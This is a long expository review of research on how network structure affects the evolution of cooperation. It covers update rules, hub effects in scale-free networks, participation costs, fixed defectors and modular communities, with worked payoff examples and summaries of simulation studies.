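Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71 percent of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough, and the threshold ratio was always above the average number of ties per agent. Cooperation became harder and eventually impossible as that average rose. But networks with the same average had quite different threshold ratios, so the average is not enough to predict the outcome.

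The strength of ties can matter more than their number. In a large population where each agent has five equally strong ties, the threshold is 5. If one of each agent's five ties is a mutual tie ten times as strong as the rest, the threshold falls to about 1.9, because most of what a cooperator gives goes to a partner who is likely to have the same strategy. Allen and colleagues saw a similar effect in data on zebras and wild asses. The networks could support cooperation when they gave preferred companions most of the weight, but counting every observed association equally made the networks so dense that they behaved like well-mixed populations. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* applies the same random-walk method to cooperation in groups.

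### Why the update rule matters

This protection depends on seemingly minor details of how agents copy each other. Under birth-death updating, an agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation under this rule. On a ring, the boundary between cooperators and defectors moves only when one of the two agents beside it reproduces. The cooperator there earns *b* − 2*c* and the defector earns *b*, so the defector always has the higher payoff. The benefit cancels out because the cooperator helps the defector it competes with. Chen and colleagues showed that, on regular networks, selection does not favour cooperation under this rule from any starting arrangement of cooperators.

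The outcome depends on whether payoffs affect birth or death, as well as on which comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares the four possible rules. Selection can favour cooperation only when payoffs affect the second event, in which the neighbours of one agent compete with each other. If payoffs affect the first event, the whole population competes at once, and the condition for success is the same as in a well-mixed population.

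Agents can also take their own earnings into account when deciding whether to copy a neighbour. If an agent weighs its current strategy against those of all its neighbours, the condition for cooperation rises to *b/c* > *k* + 2, according to Ohtsuki and colleagues. On the ring, *b/c* must therefore exceed 4 instead of 2. The condition is stricter because a defector at the edge of a cluster earns well and is less inclined to change. In Hauert's lattice simulations, where an agent looked at only one neighbour, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over was below 1/*N* however large the benefit. Clusters could still survive beside defectors for a very long time if the benefit was more than about 14 times the cost. Whether fixed ties work therefore depends partly on whether the aim is for cooperation to take over or only to survive.

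Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call the sensitivity to the order of events "especially troubling", since natural populations follow no strict order. People don't either, and may look at all their neighbours one day and at a single successful one the next. The b/c rule is good evidence that fixed ties can hold back defection, but *k* can't be taken as the exact benefit-to-cost ratio a real group needs.

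### Games in which fixed ties reduce cooperation

In the snowdrift game, a version of hawk-dove, a snowdrift blocks two drivers on their way home. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth 12 to each driver, and clearing the snow takes 10 in effort. If both shovel, they split the effort and gain 7 each. If only one shovels, that driver gains 2 and the other gains 12. If neither shovels, both gain nothing.

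In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − *c*/(2*b* − *c*), so 29 percent shovel with these payoffs. Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that fixed ties often lower this share. In Hauert's simulations on a square lattice with four neighbours, cooperators disappeared once *c*/(2*b* − *c*) was above about 0.68, and the ratio is 0.71 with these payoffs. A lone shoveller among four defectors gains 2 from each, or 8 in total, while each defector gains 12 from the shoveller, so the neighbours have no reason to copy it.

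Cooperators in this game form thin branches rather than compact clusters, because an agent whose neighbours shovel does better by staying in the car. These branches bring cooperators into contact with more defectors. This exception also depends on the update rule. When Hauert used death-birth updating, fixed ties barely lowered cooperation, and where shovelling took little effort, they did not lower it at all.

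Clustering can also become a disadvantage in public goods games. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models some groups in which each further contribution to a pot is worth more than the previous one, and others in which it is worth less. If the difference is 10 percent, three contributions count as 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 = 3.31 with increasing returns and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with diminishing returns. A multiplier then applies to the total, as in the ordinary game.

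When groups with increasing returns were rare, cooperation emerged at a lower multiplier in a well-mixed population than on a network. A likely reason is that a rare cooperator in a well-mixed population is usually the only contributor to its pot, and the first contribution counts in full. On a network, cooperators are neighbours and contribute to the same pots, so diminishing returns affect them from the start. When increasing returns were common, clustering helped cooperators, and cooperation did better on the network. With constant returns, cooperation took over in both populations only when the multiplier was above the group size, where there is no longer a dilemma. Fixed ties therefore gave cooperation no advantage in the basic game, at least in this model, where agents compare themselves with one other agent at a time.

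### Defectors that make room for cooperators

In one model, defectors helped unconditional cooperators to return. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, had five strategies compete in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unconditional cooperators always cooperate, and defectors always defect. Tit-for-tat players repeat their partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift players repeat their own last move if its payoff was high enough and otherwise switch. Extortioners cooperate just enough to keep their gains a fixed percentage above their partner's.

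When agents on a square lattice copied their neighbours, unconditional cooperators and extortioners always died out. Szolnoki and Perc then let each agent consider a random strategy, even one that no neighbour was using, and compare what it would earn against its neighbours with that strategy and with its current one. This is close to how a selfish agent would choose. Win-stay-lose-shift took over when the temptation to defect was weak, but all five strategies coexisted when it was strong.

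The strategies appeared in a fixed order. Defectors came first because they could now earn as much as the win-stay-lose-shift players around them. Among defectors, an extortioner or a tit-for-tat player earns exactly as much as a defector, so both spread there by chance. Once an area had enough extortioners, agents in it gained by cooperating unconditionally, because extortioners give something back, whereas defectors leave a cooperator with nothing or a loss. In one run, defectors were visible after 5 steps, extortioners after 10 and unconditional cooperators after 30.

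The sequence depends on agents being able to adopt a strategy that none of their neighbours use. If agents imitate their neighbours instead, extortioners do worse than cooperative strategies as soon as they become common, and they cannot return once they have died out. The model also does not show that defectors raise a group's overall cooperation, since they begin by displacing win-stay-lose-shift players, who had been cooperating with one another.

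### Defectors that never change

Nearly all these results depend on defectors being able to change strategy. Under the b/c rule, a lone defector usually disappears because a cooperating neighbour's strategy replaces its own, but a fixed defector never copies anyone. If a connected network contains one and everyone else changes strategy only by copying, with some element of chance, universal defection is the only state the population cannot leave. The population will therefore reach it eventually, whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio. Hauert describes an extreme case, a chain in which each agent's strategy can replace only that of the next agent along. Nothing can replace the strategy of the agent at the head of the chain, so all the others eventually adopt it.

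This may take a very long time, and a high ratio can keep the damage local until then. In the lattice example with *b* = 5 and no randomness, defection stops at five agents even if the original defector never changes its behaviour. But if its four neighbours resumed cooperating, it would earn 20 again and they would copy it again.

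## Do highly connected agents protect cooperation or endanger it?

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the b/c rule for networks where everyone has the same number of ties. In a scale-free network, a hub can push its whole neighbourhood towards cooperation or defection, depending largely on what a tie is worth to the hub. If every tie adds to an agent's income, hubs usually protect cooperation. If ties are costly, or bring in more requests than help, hubs lose this protective effect and may be the first to stop cooperating.

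### How defecting hubs lose their advantage

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that scale-free networks favour cooperation much more than regular ones. Half of their agents cooperated at the start. Each agent played with all its neighbours, added up its payoffs and tended to copy neighbours who had earned more. According to an early critique, *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, cooperation came to dominate at every payoff setting Santos and Pacheco tried, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, but this result depends strongly on how agents update their strategies.

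Neighbours copy a successful hub, which lowers the hub's income if it defects and raises it if it cooperates. Suppose that a cooperator gives up 1 unit for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains 3. A defecting hub with 20 cooperating neighbours earns 60. An agent with four ties cannot earn more than 12, so the hub's neighbours copy it. Once 15 of them have defected, the hub earns only 15. A cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, 15 of them cooperating, receives 45 and gives up 20, leaving it with 25. If the two hubs are connected, the defecting hub now has a neighbour that earns more and can copy it. When the defecting hub switches to cooperation, its followers tend to switch too.

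Hubs change much more slowly than the agents around them. Under Santos and Pacheco's rule, an agent picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with probability

$$\frac{\pi_Y-\pi_X}{k_{\max}\,(T-S)}$$

Here *k*<sub>max</sub> is the larger of the two agents' degrees, and *T* − *S* is the gap between what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get from one game, which is 4 in the example. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and a tie to the defecting hub earns 5. It picks the hub a quarter of the time and then copies it with probability 55/80, so it has a 17 percent chance of defecting in the first round. Once the defecting hub's income has fallen to 15, the hub picks the cooperating hub one time in 20 and copies it with probability 10/80, so its chance of switching is 0.6 percent a round. Defection can therefore spread around a hub within a few rounds,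 while the hub may need more than a hundred to switch back. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) reports a simulation in which the last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 steps. Soon after it switched, the defectors around it followed and cooperation rose sharply.

Cooperation also depends on whether the hubs have ties to one another. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compared two scale-free networks with the same degrees. They drew the ties of one at random and grew the other agent by agent, as Cardillo and Masuda did, so that the oldest agents became hubs and usually had ties to each other. Both networks supported more cooperation than a well-mixed population, and the one with connected hubs supported the most.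 Its hubs could form a cluster of cooperators, much as neighbours on a lattice do.

Santos and colleagues found that hubs did much more to offset the temptation to defect than to offset the loss a cooperator suffers against a defector, which "remains a strong deterrent of cooperation". The 2005 simulations of the prisoner's dilemma had set this loss at zero. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, tested the donation game, in which a cooperator who meets a defector loses *c*. Cooperation fell sharply and survived only in a narrow range around *b* = 1.1 and *c* = 0.1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11. The test was hard because every agent started as a defector and cooperators appeared only through random switching. Still, it suggests that a ratio of 3, which is enough to keep the well-supported hub in the example above cooperating, may be far too low to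 get cooperation started.

### Hubs create a tipping point

A cooperating hub's many ties are an advantage only if enough of its neighbours cooperate. In the example, the hub receives 3 from each cooperating neighbour and always gives up 20. With eleven cooperating neighbours it earns 13, more than any defector with four ties can. With six, it loses 2, and every defecting neighbour earns more than it does.

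Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, showed how this changes the behaviour of a whole population. They measured whether each possible share of cooperators was more likely to rise or fall, averaging over millions of simulations. On regular networks, cooperators and defectors tended to settle into a lasting mixture, as in hawk-dove. On scale-free networks, the population behaved as if it were playing a stag hunt. Cooperation spread towards the whole population if the share of cooperators was above a critical level, and defection did if it was below.

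The critical share also changed during a run, falling as cooperators gathered around hubs, so cooperation could recover if enough cooperators survived the early losses. Two runs had identical payoffs, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, and each started with 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators. One ended in full cooperation and the other in full defection, depending on whether cooperators occupied the hubs in time.

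A lone cooperator's position matters for the same reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, calculated that under weak selection, a cooperator with more neighbours has a better chance of taking over the population. However, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, conclude that large populations need some inequality in the number of ties, but that moderate inequality works better than extreme inequality.

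### When ties are costly

The main objection to Santos and Pacheco's finding is that their hubs earned high payoffs just by playing more games. In their model, no game left an agent worse off than not playing. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, subtracted a fixed amount *h* from each agent's payoff for every tie, whether the agent cooperated or not. On a regular network, this changes nothing, because every agent loses the same total and agents copy each other according to differences in payoff. A hub, however, loses far more than its neighbours.

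Masuda simulated 5,000 agents with eight ties each on average. Agents earned 1 for mutual cooperation, *T* for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise, before the charge *h* was deducted. When *h* was below about 0.24, hubs earned more than other agents and cooperation spread from them. Above that, hubs earned less and began to copy their less connected neighbours. At *h* = 0.3, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than regular ones only if *T* was at most 1.4. At *h* = 0.6, the limit on *T* fell to 1.1, and at *h* = 1 scale-free networks had no advantage.

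When *h* was 2 or more, scale-free networks seemed to do well again because agents with few ties had hardly changed strategy. Half of all agents cooperated at the start, and about half still did after 5,000 generations. Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually, though some agents with few ties kept their initial strategy for more than 300,000 generations.

Averaging payoffs per tie also removes the advantage a hub gets from playing more games. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* calls the choice between sums and averages "a crucial determinant of the evolutionary outcome". This choice greatly affects the comparison between the cooperating hub, which has 15 cooperators among its 20 neighbours, and a defector that has four ties, one to the hub and one to another cooperator.

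| How payoffs count | Cooperating hub | Defecting neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Added up, with free ties | 25 | 6 |
| Added up, with a charge of 1.5 per tie | −5 | 0 |
| Averaged per tie | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The defector has good reason to copy the hub if ties are free and payoffs are summed. Under either of the other methods of calculating payoffs, the hub has reason to copy the defector instead, even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

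Szolnoki and colleagues gradually changed each agent's payoff from a sum over its ties to an average, and cooperation declined continuously. With full averaging, cooperators practically disappeared when the temptation to defect was above 1.2. If even a small part of the payoff still grew with the number of ties, cooperators held most of the hubs, and strategies still spread mainly from agents with many ties to agents with few. Cooperation was weaker because the hubs switched strategies more often, so they could not spread it reliably.

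Even when payoffs are summed, highly connected agents do not always protect cooperation. In Cardillo and Masuda's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, a scale-free network considerably raised cooperation among uncommitted agents only when more than a quarter of the population were committed cooperators.

One reply from defenders of the hub effect is that many people have a fixed amount of time or money to divide among their contacts, so a hub that helps 20 neighbours need not spend 20 times as much as an agent that helps one. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports that cooperators' advantage on scale-free networks grows dramatically when each spends the same total, split evenly among its neighbours. In the example, if every cooperator spends 1 in total and the hub's neighbours have four ties each, the hub receives 3/4 from each of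 its 15 cooperating neighbours and keeps 10.25 after spending 1 itself. The defecting neighbour would receive only 0.9.

Ichinose and Sayama found that the choice between summing and averaging payoffs matters less in dense networks. As they raised the average number of ties from 4 to 16, cooperation fell with summed payoffs but rose with averaged ones. They attribute the rise to cooperators being rare at the start, because extra ties make a rare cooperator more likely to have another as a neighbour. Once cooperation is common, extra ties help defectors instead.

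Letting ties change can also help cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma* (2010) accepts that unequal networks do not help when ties are fixed and payoffs are averaged. But when ties changed quickly and enough agents cooperated at the start, cooperation emerged whether payoffs were summed or averaged.

These replies limit Masuda's objection without refuting it. A trader with many partners may well profit from each of them, so the hub effect is plausible in trade. But Masuda suggests that people in environmental problems and political conflicts often have to take part at a cost, and that even the best outcome available to them may be bad. We therefore can't predict whether hubs will protect cooperation just from knowing that a network is scale-free.

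### When hubs receive more requests than help

Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation*, modelled a situation in which having many ties is mainly a burden. In each round, every agent asks one randomly chosen neighbour for help. The neighbour agrees with some probability, and if it does, it loses *c* and the asker gains *b*. Each agent becomes more willing to help as its accumulated payoff rises and less willing as it falls. Agents do not copy one another or need to know who helped or refused. Utkovski and colleagues describe this rule as "help anyone if helped by someone".

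An agent can receive many requests in a round but makes only one. The expected number it receives is its neighbourhood importance index,

$$z_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{1}{k_j}$$

where *N*(*i*) is the set of its neighbours and *k<sub>j</sub>* is the degree of neighbour *j*. A neighbour with four ties asks this agent a quarter of the time, and one with 20 ties asks it a twentieth of the time. A hub with 20 neighbours that have four ties each therefore has a *z* of 5. An agent with four neighbours, one with 20 ties and three with four, has a *z* of 0.8. The average over any network is exactly 1, because everyone sends one request per round. On a regular network, every agent has a *z* of 1.

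If everybody always helps, agent *i* gains *b* from its own request and pays *cz<sub>i</sub>* for the requests it grants. It can keep this up only if *b* is at least *cz<sub>i</sub>*. Otherwise, its accumulated payoff keeps falling and it helps less. For everyone to cooperate fully, the condition must hold even for the agent with the largest *z*:

$$\frac{b}{c}\ge z_{\max}$$

This condition is also sufficient as long as *b* is larger than *c*. Suppose it holds but some agents settle at helping less than always. Such an agent's gain, *b* times its neighbours' average willingness, must equal its cost, *cz<sub>i</sub>* times its own willingness, or its willingness would still be changing. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is below *b/c*, the agent must be more willing than its neighbours are on average, which is impossible for the least willing agent in the network. That agent must therefore have a *z* of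 exactly *b/c*, and all its neighbours must be equally unwilling. The same then applies to their neighbours, and eventually to the whole network. Everyone would have a *z* of *b/c*, which is above 1, but the average has to be 1.

A regular network thus reaches full cooperation as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost, while a scale-free network with a hub whose *z* is 5 needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 5. In simulations with 1,000 agents averaging eight ties each, the scale-free network needed the highest ratio for full cooperation, followed by the random network and the small-world network.

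Santos and Pacheco's model, whose result looks like the opposite of this one, gives hubs more chances to benefit. Its hub can receive a benefit through each of its 20 ties in every round, whereas a hub here receives at most one and may have to grant many requests. Utkovski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to such differences and advise interpreting each finding only within its own model.

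### Fixed defectors in a network with hubs

Utkovski and colleagues then made some agents fixed defectors, which ask for help but never give any. If only *q<sub>i</sub>* of an agent's *k<sub>i</sub>* neighbours are not fixed defectors, at most a share *q<sub>i</sub>*/*k<sub>i</sub>* of its requests can succeed. The number of requests it receives stays the same. To remain a full cooperator, it therefore needs

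$$\frac{b}{c}\ge \frac{k_i}{q_i}\,z_i$$

When *b/c* is 1.5, an agent with eight neighbours and a *z* of 1 can cooperate fully even if two of them are fixed defectors, because the right-hand side is 8/6, or 1.33. With three fixed defectors, the right-hand side is 8/5, or 1.6, and the agent will start refusing some requests. This calculation assumes that the remaining neighbours always help. If they help less because of fixed defectors near them, two fixed defectors may be enough to make the agent refuse some requests.

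A lower *z* makes an agent much more tolerant of defectors. At the same ratio, an agent with a *z* of 0.5 can have five fixed defectors among its eight neighbours, since 8/3 × 0.5 is 1.33. Scale-free networks contain many agents with a low *z*, because a hub spreads its requests over so many neighbours that each rarely receives one.

Adding fixed defectors therefore reverses the ranking of the networks. Without them, the scale-free network needs the highest benefit-to-cost ratio for full cooperation. When Utkovski and colleagues placed fixed defectors at random in networks of 100 agents, the scale-free network was the most robust, followed closely by the random network, and the small-world and regular networks were the least robust. The scale-free network has more agents in very bad and very good positions. The bad positions make full cooperation harder to reach, because it depends on the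 worst-placed agent, but the good positions make the network more robust to fixed defectors, because that depends on the best-placed agents.

A network counted as robust in this test if at least one full cooperator survived, even if the other agents cooperated far less than before. The result therefore does not show that scale-free networks keep a higher cooperation rate or greater welfare when fixed defectors are present. It also assumes that agents give all their past payoffs equal weight. In that case, an agent that is losing out helps less until it breaks even, so fixed defectors cannot exploit it indefinitely. If recent rounds count for more, Utkovski and colleagues show that agents can keep losing when *b/c* is low.

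Random placement also matters because it rarely puts a fixed defector on a hub. If an agent never helps, its *z* is also the number of requests it refuses each round. A fixed defector on a hub with a *z* of 5 refuses five requests a round, while one placed at random refuses one on average. *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013) describes a similar earlier finding, in which cooperation survived the random removal of agents but declined rapidly under targeted attack.

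Hubs protect cooperation in these models only if they respond to their own losses, so a fixed defector on a hub would also stop the feedback that Santos and Pacheco found. In the example with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the defecting hub eventually copies its richer, cooperating neighbour, which a fixed defector would never do. With only two cooperating neighbours left, a fixed defector still earns 6, while a neighbouring cooperator with four ties earns at most 5 and may copy it. The hub could therefore turn nearly all of its ordinary neighbours into defectors.

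### One agent who compares itself with others

A single unusual agent can also affect a network without always defecting. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, let an agent's success depend on its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own. In place of its own payoff *u<sub>i</sub>*, they use

$$u_i+\lambda_i\,\bar u_{N(i)}$$

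where the second part is λ<sub>*i*</sub> times the average payoff of the agent's neighbours. If λ is positive, which they call assimilative comparison, an agent counts as more successful when its neighbours do well. If it is negative, or contrastive, the agent counts as more successful when they do badly. With λ at zero, only its own payoff matters. Agents do not choose their strategies with this formula. It determines how likely others are to take over an agent's strategy under the death-birth rule.

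In the model without comparison, scale-free networks did slightly worse than the others. With 50 agents and about four ties each, cooperation needed a ratio of 4.57 on a regular network, 4.60 on a small-world network and 5.12 on a scale-free one. An agent's payoff in this model depends on the share of its neighbours who cooperate, so a hub earns nothing extra from having more neighbours.

When every agent compares itself with others, the required ratio changes a lot. If the regular network has no triangles, Xiong and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about 3.4 when every agent's λ is 0.5 and about 8.1 when it is −0.5.

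Even one comparing agent shifted the threshold, most of all in scale-free networks. The shift was roughly proportional to the agent's degree (its number of ties). Assimilative comparison by a hub lowered the ratio that cooperation needed, while contrastive comparison raised it. Agents at the edge of the network had little effect. A likely reason is that under death-birth updating an agent competes to fill every vacancy next to it, and hubs have more neighbours.

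However, the single agent had to be extreme. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the effect with λ at 5 and −5, so the neighbours' average payoff counts five times as much as the agent's own. They did not fit these values to observations of people, and the thresholds assume weak selection. The model shows that a hub's traits can matter far more than anyone else's, but not how much one envious or generous person would change a real group.

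### When behaviour changes for other reasons

In most of these models, agents change their behaviour only because of what happens in the network. People also change theirs because of a new job, a news story or curiosity. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, examined what happens when such outside influences are frequent. With probability μ, an agent switches strategy for a reason unrelated to its neighbours. Otherwise, it compares its total payoff with that of one random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy, as in Cardillo and Masuda's model.

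If μ is close to 1, about half the agents cooperate at any time, and payoffs move that share only slightly. Mittal and colleagues worked out the direction for any network under weak selection. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, payoffs push cooperation above one half if

$$T-S<\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$$

where κ lies halfway between the average number of ties per agent and the average number their neighbours have. On a regular network with four ties each, κ is 4 and the limit is 0.6. Suppose that another network has the same average of four ties, but agents' neighbours have eight on average because many of them are hubs. Then κ is 6 and the limit rises to 0.71. Unequal degree helps in this model, but only to the extent that it gives agents better-connected neighbours.

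That help can never be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where *T* is above 1 and *S* is below 0. *T* − *S* is therefore more than 1, and the limit is always less than 1. In the games Mittal and colleagues simulated, cooperation kept its majority under frequent outside influences only when it was the more profitable choice whatever the other player did. When these random influences were rare, the more unequal networks could favour cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Frequent outside influences can therefore cancel the hubs' protection, even though they favour neither strategy.

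Mittal and colleagues also applied their method to a pattern from laboratory experiments, in which people respond weakly to how many of their neighbours cooperated. If people respond to the share of cooperating neighbours, the predicted cooperation rate is about 35 percent on every network. If they respond to the number, each additional tie per person adds about 0.6 percentage points to the predicted rate. How unequally the ties are distributed does not matter in either case, because people who do not compare payoffs have no reason to copy a hub for its high payoff. BIFI's *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* describes an experiment that agrees with this prediction.

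## Do separate communities contain selfish behaviour or entrench it?

Most social networks divide into communities with few ties between them. The scarcity of ties may keep defection in one community from spreading to the others, but it can also leave a community stuck with bad behaviour, because its members mostly see and copy one another. Simulations have mainly supported containment, while a recent experiment with language-model agents supports entrenchment.

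### Attacks on two real networks

*Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks* (Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, 2008) simulated the prisoner's dilemma on two networks built from records of real contacts. The first has 1,133 email addresses at a Spanish university, with ties between people who wrote to each other. The second has 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP, with ties between people who vouched for each other's keys. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 1, defecting against a cooperator earned *b* (between 1 and 2), and any other outcome earned nothing. After each round, every agent copied its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than it had.

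The two networks have almost the same clustering, but as *b* rose from 1 to 2, the share of cooperators on the email network fell from nearly 100 percent to about 15 percent. On the PGP network it hardly changed until *b* reached 2. Lozano and colleagues attribute this difference to the networks' communities. The email communities have many ties to one another and no clear leaders, while the PGP communities have few ties to one another and are organised around local hubs.

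A second paper, *Community connectivity and heterogeneity* (2008), started with everyone cooperating and turned the most central people into defectors. A person's centrality was the number of shortest paths between other people that run through them. On the email network, one defector in the most central position could end all cooperation if *b* was high enough, and about six were enough at any *b*. On the PGP network, cooperation collapsed only after the most central quarter of members, about 2,670 people, had become defectors.

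Lozano and colleagues use 13 agents to show how defection spreads between communities. A central agent has ties to three local leaders, who have three followers each. If only the central agent defects, it earns 3*b*, while each leader earns 3 from its followers. The leaders copy the central agent, the followers copy the leaders, and all cooperation ends. If one of the leaders also defects from the start, the central agent earns only 2*b*. When *b* is below 1.5, the other two leaders earn more than that, so they keep cooperating and the central agent later copies them. Ten of the 13 agents end up cooperating. A second defector can therefore reduce the damage by lowering the first one's payoff.

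The central agent and the second leader return to cooperation in this example because they, like everyone else, copy higher earners. If both were fixed defectors, the other two leaders would still not defect, and eight agents would keep cooperating.

Two networks are too few to isolate the effect of communities. PGP users also average only 4.6 ties, compared with 9.6 in the email network, and having fewer ties usually helps cooperation anyway. Lozano and colleagues therefore built artificial networks that varied the ties between communities and the presence of local hubs, and these reproduced the contrast between the two real networks. But the artificial version of the PGP network lost cooperation gradually as they added defectors, so the sudden collapse when a quarter of agents were defectors may be peculiar to the real one.

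### How separate should communities be?

In *Network Modularity is essential for evolution of cooperation under uncertainty*, Gianetto and Heydari (2015) compared 21 networks, most with 24 agents. They did not plant any defectors. Each agent started with random probabilities of cooperating on the first move (trust), after its partner cooperated (reciprocity) and after its partner defected (forgiveness). Neighbours played a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, and agents tended to adjust their strategies towards those of neighbours who had earned more.

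Gianetto and Heydari found that, of the network properties they measured, modularity had the strongest association with cooperation. Agents on the most modular network were 2.4 times as likely to forgive a defection as agents on the complete network. Reciprocity was about 50% higher and trust about 20% higher. They suggest that forgiving agents did better in separate communities because outsiders had little chance to exploit them, and that an early distrustful move mostly affected the community where it happened.

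They also derived how separate a community needs to be, using the same payoffs as Lozano and colleagues. A cooperator at the edge of a cooperating community earns *k*<sub>in</sub>, the number of its neighbours inside. A defector next to it with *k<sub>j</sub>* neighbours can earn up to *bk<sub>j</sub>*, so the community is certain to be safe only if *k*<sub>in</sub> is larger than that. For cooperation to spread into a community of defectors, a defector at its edge must earn less than a cooperating neighbour. The defector earns *b* from each of its *k*<sub>out</sub> neighbours outside, and the cooperator earns at most *k<sub>j</sub>* − 1. Together, the two conditions give

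$$k_{\text{in}} > b\,k_j > b\,(b\,k_{\text{out}}+1) > b^2\,k_{\text{out}}$$

When *b* is 1.5, agents at the edge of a community need more than 2.25 times as many ties inside it as outside. A greater temptation to defect requires a more separate community.

In *Sparse cliques trump scale-free networks in coordination and competition* (2016), Gianetto and Heydari tested networks with modularity up to nearly 0.9. Modularity helped in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, but not in the stag hunt. The more modular networks also tended to have fewer ties per agent. Cooperation was poor on several highly modular networks whose communities had so many internal ties that each behaved like a small well-mixed population.

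The best network consisted of sparsely connected cliques, and it improved further when Gianetto and Heydari added ties between neighbouring cliques without creating new triangles. Each tie raised cooperation by about 1 percent relative to the complete network, for a total of 10 percent after ten ties, even though the ties lowered modularity by 9 percent. A little more contact between communities can therefore increase cooperation.

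Calculations under weak selection support the same conclusion. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (2018) considers communities in which more than half of all possible ties exist. Selection does not favour cooperation in any of these communities alone, however large the benefit. It can favour cooperation when a few ties connect the communities, but not when there are too many. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) finds that, for a given size and modularity, dividing a network into more communities lowers the required benefit-to-cost ratio. Connecting communities through intermediaries also promotes cooperation more than connecting them directly.

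Allen and colleagues give an extreme example with stars, in which every agent except the hub has a tie only to the hub. A single star can't support cooperation at any ratio. All the outer agents have the same neighbour, so a cooperator among them is no better placed than its rivals. If the hubs of *m* large stars all have ties to one another, the required ratio becomes

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^*=\frac{3m-1}{2m-2}$$

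This is 2.5 for two stars and 1.6 for ten, and it approaches 1.5 as more stars join.

*Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) describes a network made of one star community and one complete community, where selection works against cooperation at every benefit-to-cost ratio. If the population alternates between two such networks, selection favours cooperation when the ratio is above about 7.

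### Communities of conditional cooperators

Communities can protect cooperation even when agents pay no attention to payoffs. Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, simulated conditional cooperators, who cooperate if a large enough share of their neighbours did so in the last round. Everyone cooperated at first. Spencer then made a random share of agents defect, usually for six rounds, and then follow the same rule as the rest. Spencer counted cooperation as collapsed if fewer than 15 percent of agents were cooperating at the end.

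The networks began as separate communities of ten, in which every member had a tie to every other. As Spencer replaced more of these ties with random ones, many of them to other communities, smaller shocks were enough to make cooperation collapse. Clustering helped only above a threshold, which was higher when agents needed a larger share of their neighbours to cooperate. In a society of five communities, the threshold was about 0.35 when agents needed 60 percent of their neighbours to cooperate and about 0.75 when they needed 80 percent. When agents needed very few cooperating neighbours, cooperation was so robust that clustering made no difference. Spencer found much the same pattern in a network of 1,421 Norwegian company directors.

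Spencer also used the five networks from Suri and Watts's experiments. Agents needed four of their five neighbours to cooperate. A collapse meant that no more than 30 percent of agents cooperated at the end.

| Network | Chance of collapse with 20% initial defectors | With 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 11% | 89.5% |
| Groups joined in pairs | 11.5% | 91.5% |
| Ring of loosely joined groups | 21% | 94% |
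| Small-world | 64.5% | 99.5% |
| Random regular | 72% | 99.5% |

The first row can be checked by hand. In a group of six, one defector leaves each of the others with four cooperating neighbours, so they keep cooperating, but two defectors cause the whole group to stop. If each agent has a 20 percent chance of starting as a defector, a group has at most one defector about 66 percent of the time. Cooperation falls to 30 percent or less only if at least three of the four groups stop cooperating, and the chance of that is about 12 percent, close to Spencer's 11 percent. On the random network, an agent who stops cooperating has neighbours in many parts of the network, and any of them who already has one other defecting neighbour will stop too.

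When 45 percent of agents start as defectors, the type of network hardly matters, because nearly every group has too many defectors. Spencer suggests that this is why Suri and Watts found no significant difference between networks in their experiments with people. But Spencer chose the 80 percent requirement because it made cooperation collapse on all five networks, as it had in the experiments. The simulations therefore show only that the explanation is possible.

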